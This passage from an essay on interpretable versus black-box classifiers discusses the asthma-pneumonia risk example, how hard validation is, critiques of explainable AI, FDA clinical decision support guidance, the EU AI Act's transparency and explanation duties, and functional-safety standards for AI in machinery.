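The most direct reply to London is that the asthma pattern held up on the test data. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores better on the test set if it predicts that asthma lowers the risk, because asthma patients in those hospitals did have a lower risk. Caruana adds that the same model would be right for an insurer who wants to know how many patients will survive, but wrong for a doctor deciding whom to admit.

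London can answer that the models were tested on the wrong task. Nobody had tested them on choosing patients for home treatment, so by his standard nobody should have used them for it. This is a good answer, but the right test is harder to carry out. Cooper and colleagues considered an ideal study that would assign pneumonia patients at random to home or hospital, and rejected it as unethical because some severely ill patients would be treated at home. They proposed instead to randomise which clinicians have the program.

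Even that trial could overlook a small group. Suppose a program sends 10,000 patients home, 500 of them with asthma, and 5% of the asthmatics die but only 1% of the others. The total is 25 + 95 = 120 deaths, or 1.2%, which is close to the 1% that the clinicians accepted. Analysing asthmatics separately would reveal the problem, but the researchers would first have to think of asthma, and a readable model can suggest which groups to check.

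Industry often cannot run the tests that London asks for. To show with 95% confidence that a program misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous faults, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 such faults without a miss. Jakobs and colleagues had two dangerous faults. Drug trials also have hundreds or thousands of patients, while a plant may have one turbine of its kind. When failures are this rare, checking the classifier against known physics may provide the best evidence available, even though it is weaker than evidence from a large trial.

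Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot reliably explain a complex model's individual decisions. A heatmap may show that a network relied on part of a lung image without showing whether it responded to a sign of disease there or to something irrelevant, and doctors tend to assume the interpretation they prefer. They therefore recommend thorough validation, including at other hospitals, as the more direct way to make AI safe.

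The criticism by Ghassemi and colleagues applies strongly to surrogate rules, which programs fit around one case, and so to the arguments from overriding and accountability when those depend on surrogates. It hardly applies to a classifier that computes its verdict from the printed rule, because the explanation matches the computation, though the rule's wording may still mislead. The criticism also allows for inspection before use, since Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers and auditors study a model as a whole, as the doctors and researchers did in Pittsburgh.

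Neither side defends the use of untested rules. They disagree about what to do when a black box is more accurate than a readable model. This was hardly an issue with the 14,199 pneumonia patients, where the readable model of 2015 had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above a random forest's 0.846. Caruana considers it as accurate as the project's best networks. Rudin expects readable models to commonly match black boxes on data with a few meaningful features. For images, black boxes can be much more accurate, and London's argument is then stronger.

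### Medical software in the United States

As of December 2026, neither American law nor EU law nor the main functional-safety standards require a diagnostic classifier to produce rules. American law comes closest to rewarding them. Congress decided in 2016 that some decision software for clinicians does not count as a medical device, which frees it from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The current interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. To escape device regulation, the software must meet four conditions:

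- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works with medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Under the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, general method (which may be machine learning), underlying data and validation results. For each patient, the software should also point out relevant unknowns, such as missing values. The FDA writes that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, for instance how the patient's data matched the criteria in a guideline. A rule-based program can easily show this. The guidance is not binding,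 however, and developers may meet the condition another way.

A program that fails a condition is still legal, but as a device it is subject to FDA oversight of its safety and effectiveness. The law thus lets developers rely either on clinicians checking the reasons or on the FDA, which is a workable compromise between Rudin's position and London's.

The first route is not available for urgent decisions. The FDA thinks a clinician with little time is unlikely to review the basis of a recommendation, and it warns that people in a hurry rely too much on automated advice. A program that estimates a patient's general cardiovascular risk may avoid oversight, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours is still a device. The ward network that Brown and colleagues explained to nurses and physicians also predicts deterioration within 24 hours, so it would probably be a device however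 good its explanations were. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has still not defined when a decision is time-critical. Even so, many of the most dangerous errors happen when nobody has time to read a rule, so the agency's position limits the argument for rules.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices with AI, which fall under Annex I, and the uses listed in Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties because the technical standards were not ready.

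| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it properly, with instructions that cover accuracy and limits | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Human oversight by people who can interpret the output, resist over-reliance and override the system | Same dates |
| 86 | A right for affected people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

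Article 13 requires information that helps explain the output only "where applicable", and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools without prescribing any. A manufacturer could try to comply by providing extracted rules, feature attributions, or good instructions and training. Medical device manufacturers may also face only some of the Act's duties. The European Union has told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law already gives equal protection and can replace parts of the Act. A system model already on sale before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly.

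Article 86 gives patients a more limited right to explanation than its title suggests. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* limits the right to systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, which covers critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. A patient triaged by a hospital's emergency software could use the right, but most patients who receive an ordinary diagnosis could not. The hospital has to explain the decision, but it does not have to show how the classifier computed its output.

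The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. The European Commission's *Article 86* (2026) shows that the amended text still contains the right, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027, so affected people may find the right difficult to enforce until then.

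The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people a right to information about decisions that a computer makes alone. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, Article 86 matters only where that right does not apply. The GDPR right will often not apply when a doctor makes the diagnosis herself and only consults a program.

### Safety standards for machines

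The European Union also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A part counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A program that only helps a plant schedule maintenance more cheaply will usually not count, even if it diagnoses the same fault as a program that shuts the machine down.

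Engineers who build automatic shutdowns follow functional-safety standards. The general standard, IEC 61508, assigns each safety function a level from 1 to 4 according to how often it may fail. A function that acts only occasionally must fail in fewer than 1 in 10 emergencies at level 1 and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at level 4, so a classifier that misses 1 dangerous fault in 100 could reach only level 1. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4, and it makes no exception for AI that explains its decisions.

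The newer technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how AI could be used in safety functions. It treats transparency and explainability as one of several desirable properties, along with robustness, and as a technical report it sets no requirements. It sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can assess them with existing safety standards. A short list of crisp rules should be among the easiest to assess, because engineers can review and test it line by line.

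The report also describes a supervising function that keeps an AI system within safe limits. For a compressor, this could be a conventional circuit that stops the machine whenever the pressure exceeds a fixed value, whatever the network's diagnosis. The circuit applies a crisp rule that engineers wrote and can test, and it protects the plant but does not explain the network.
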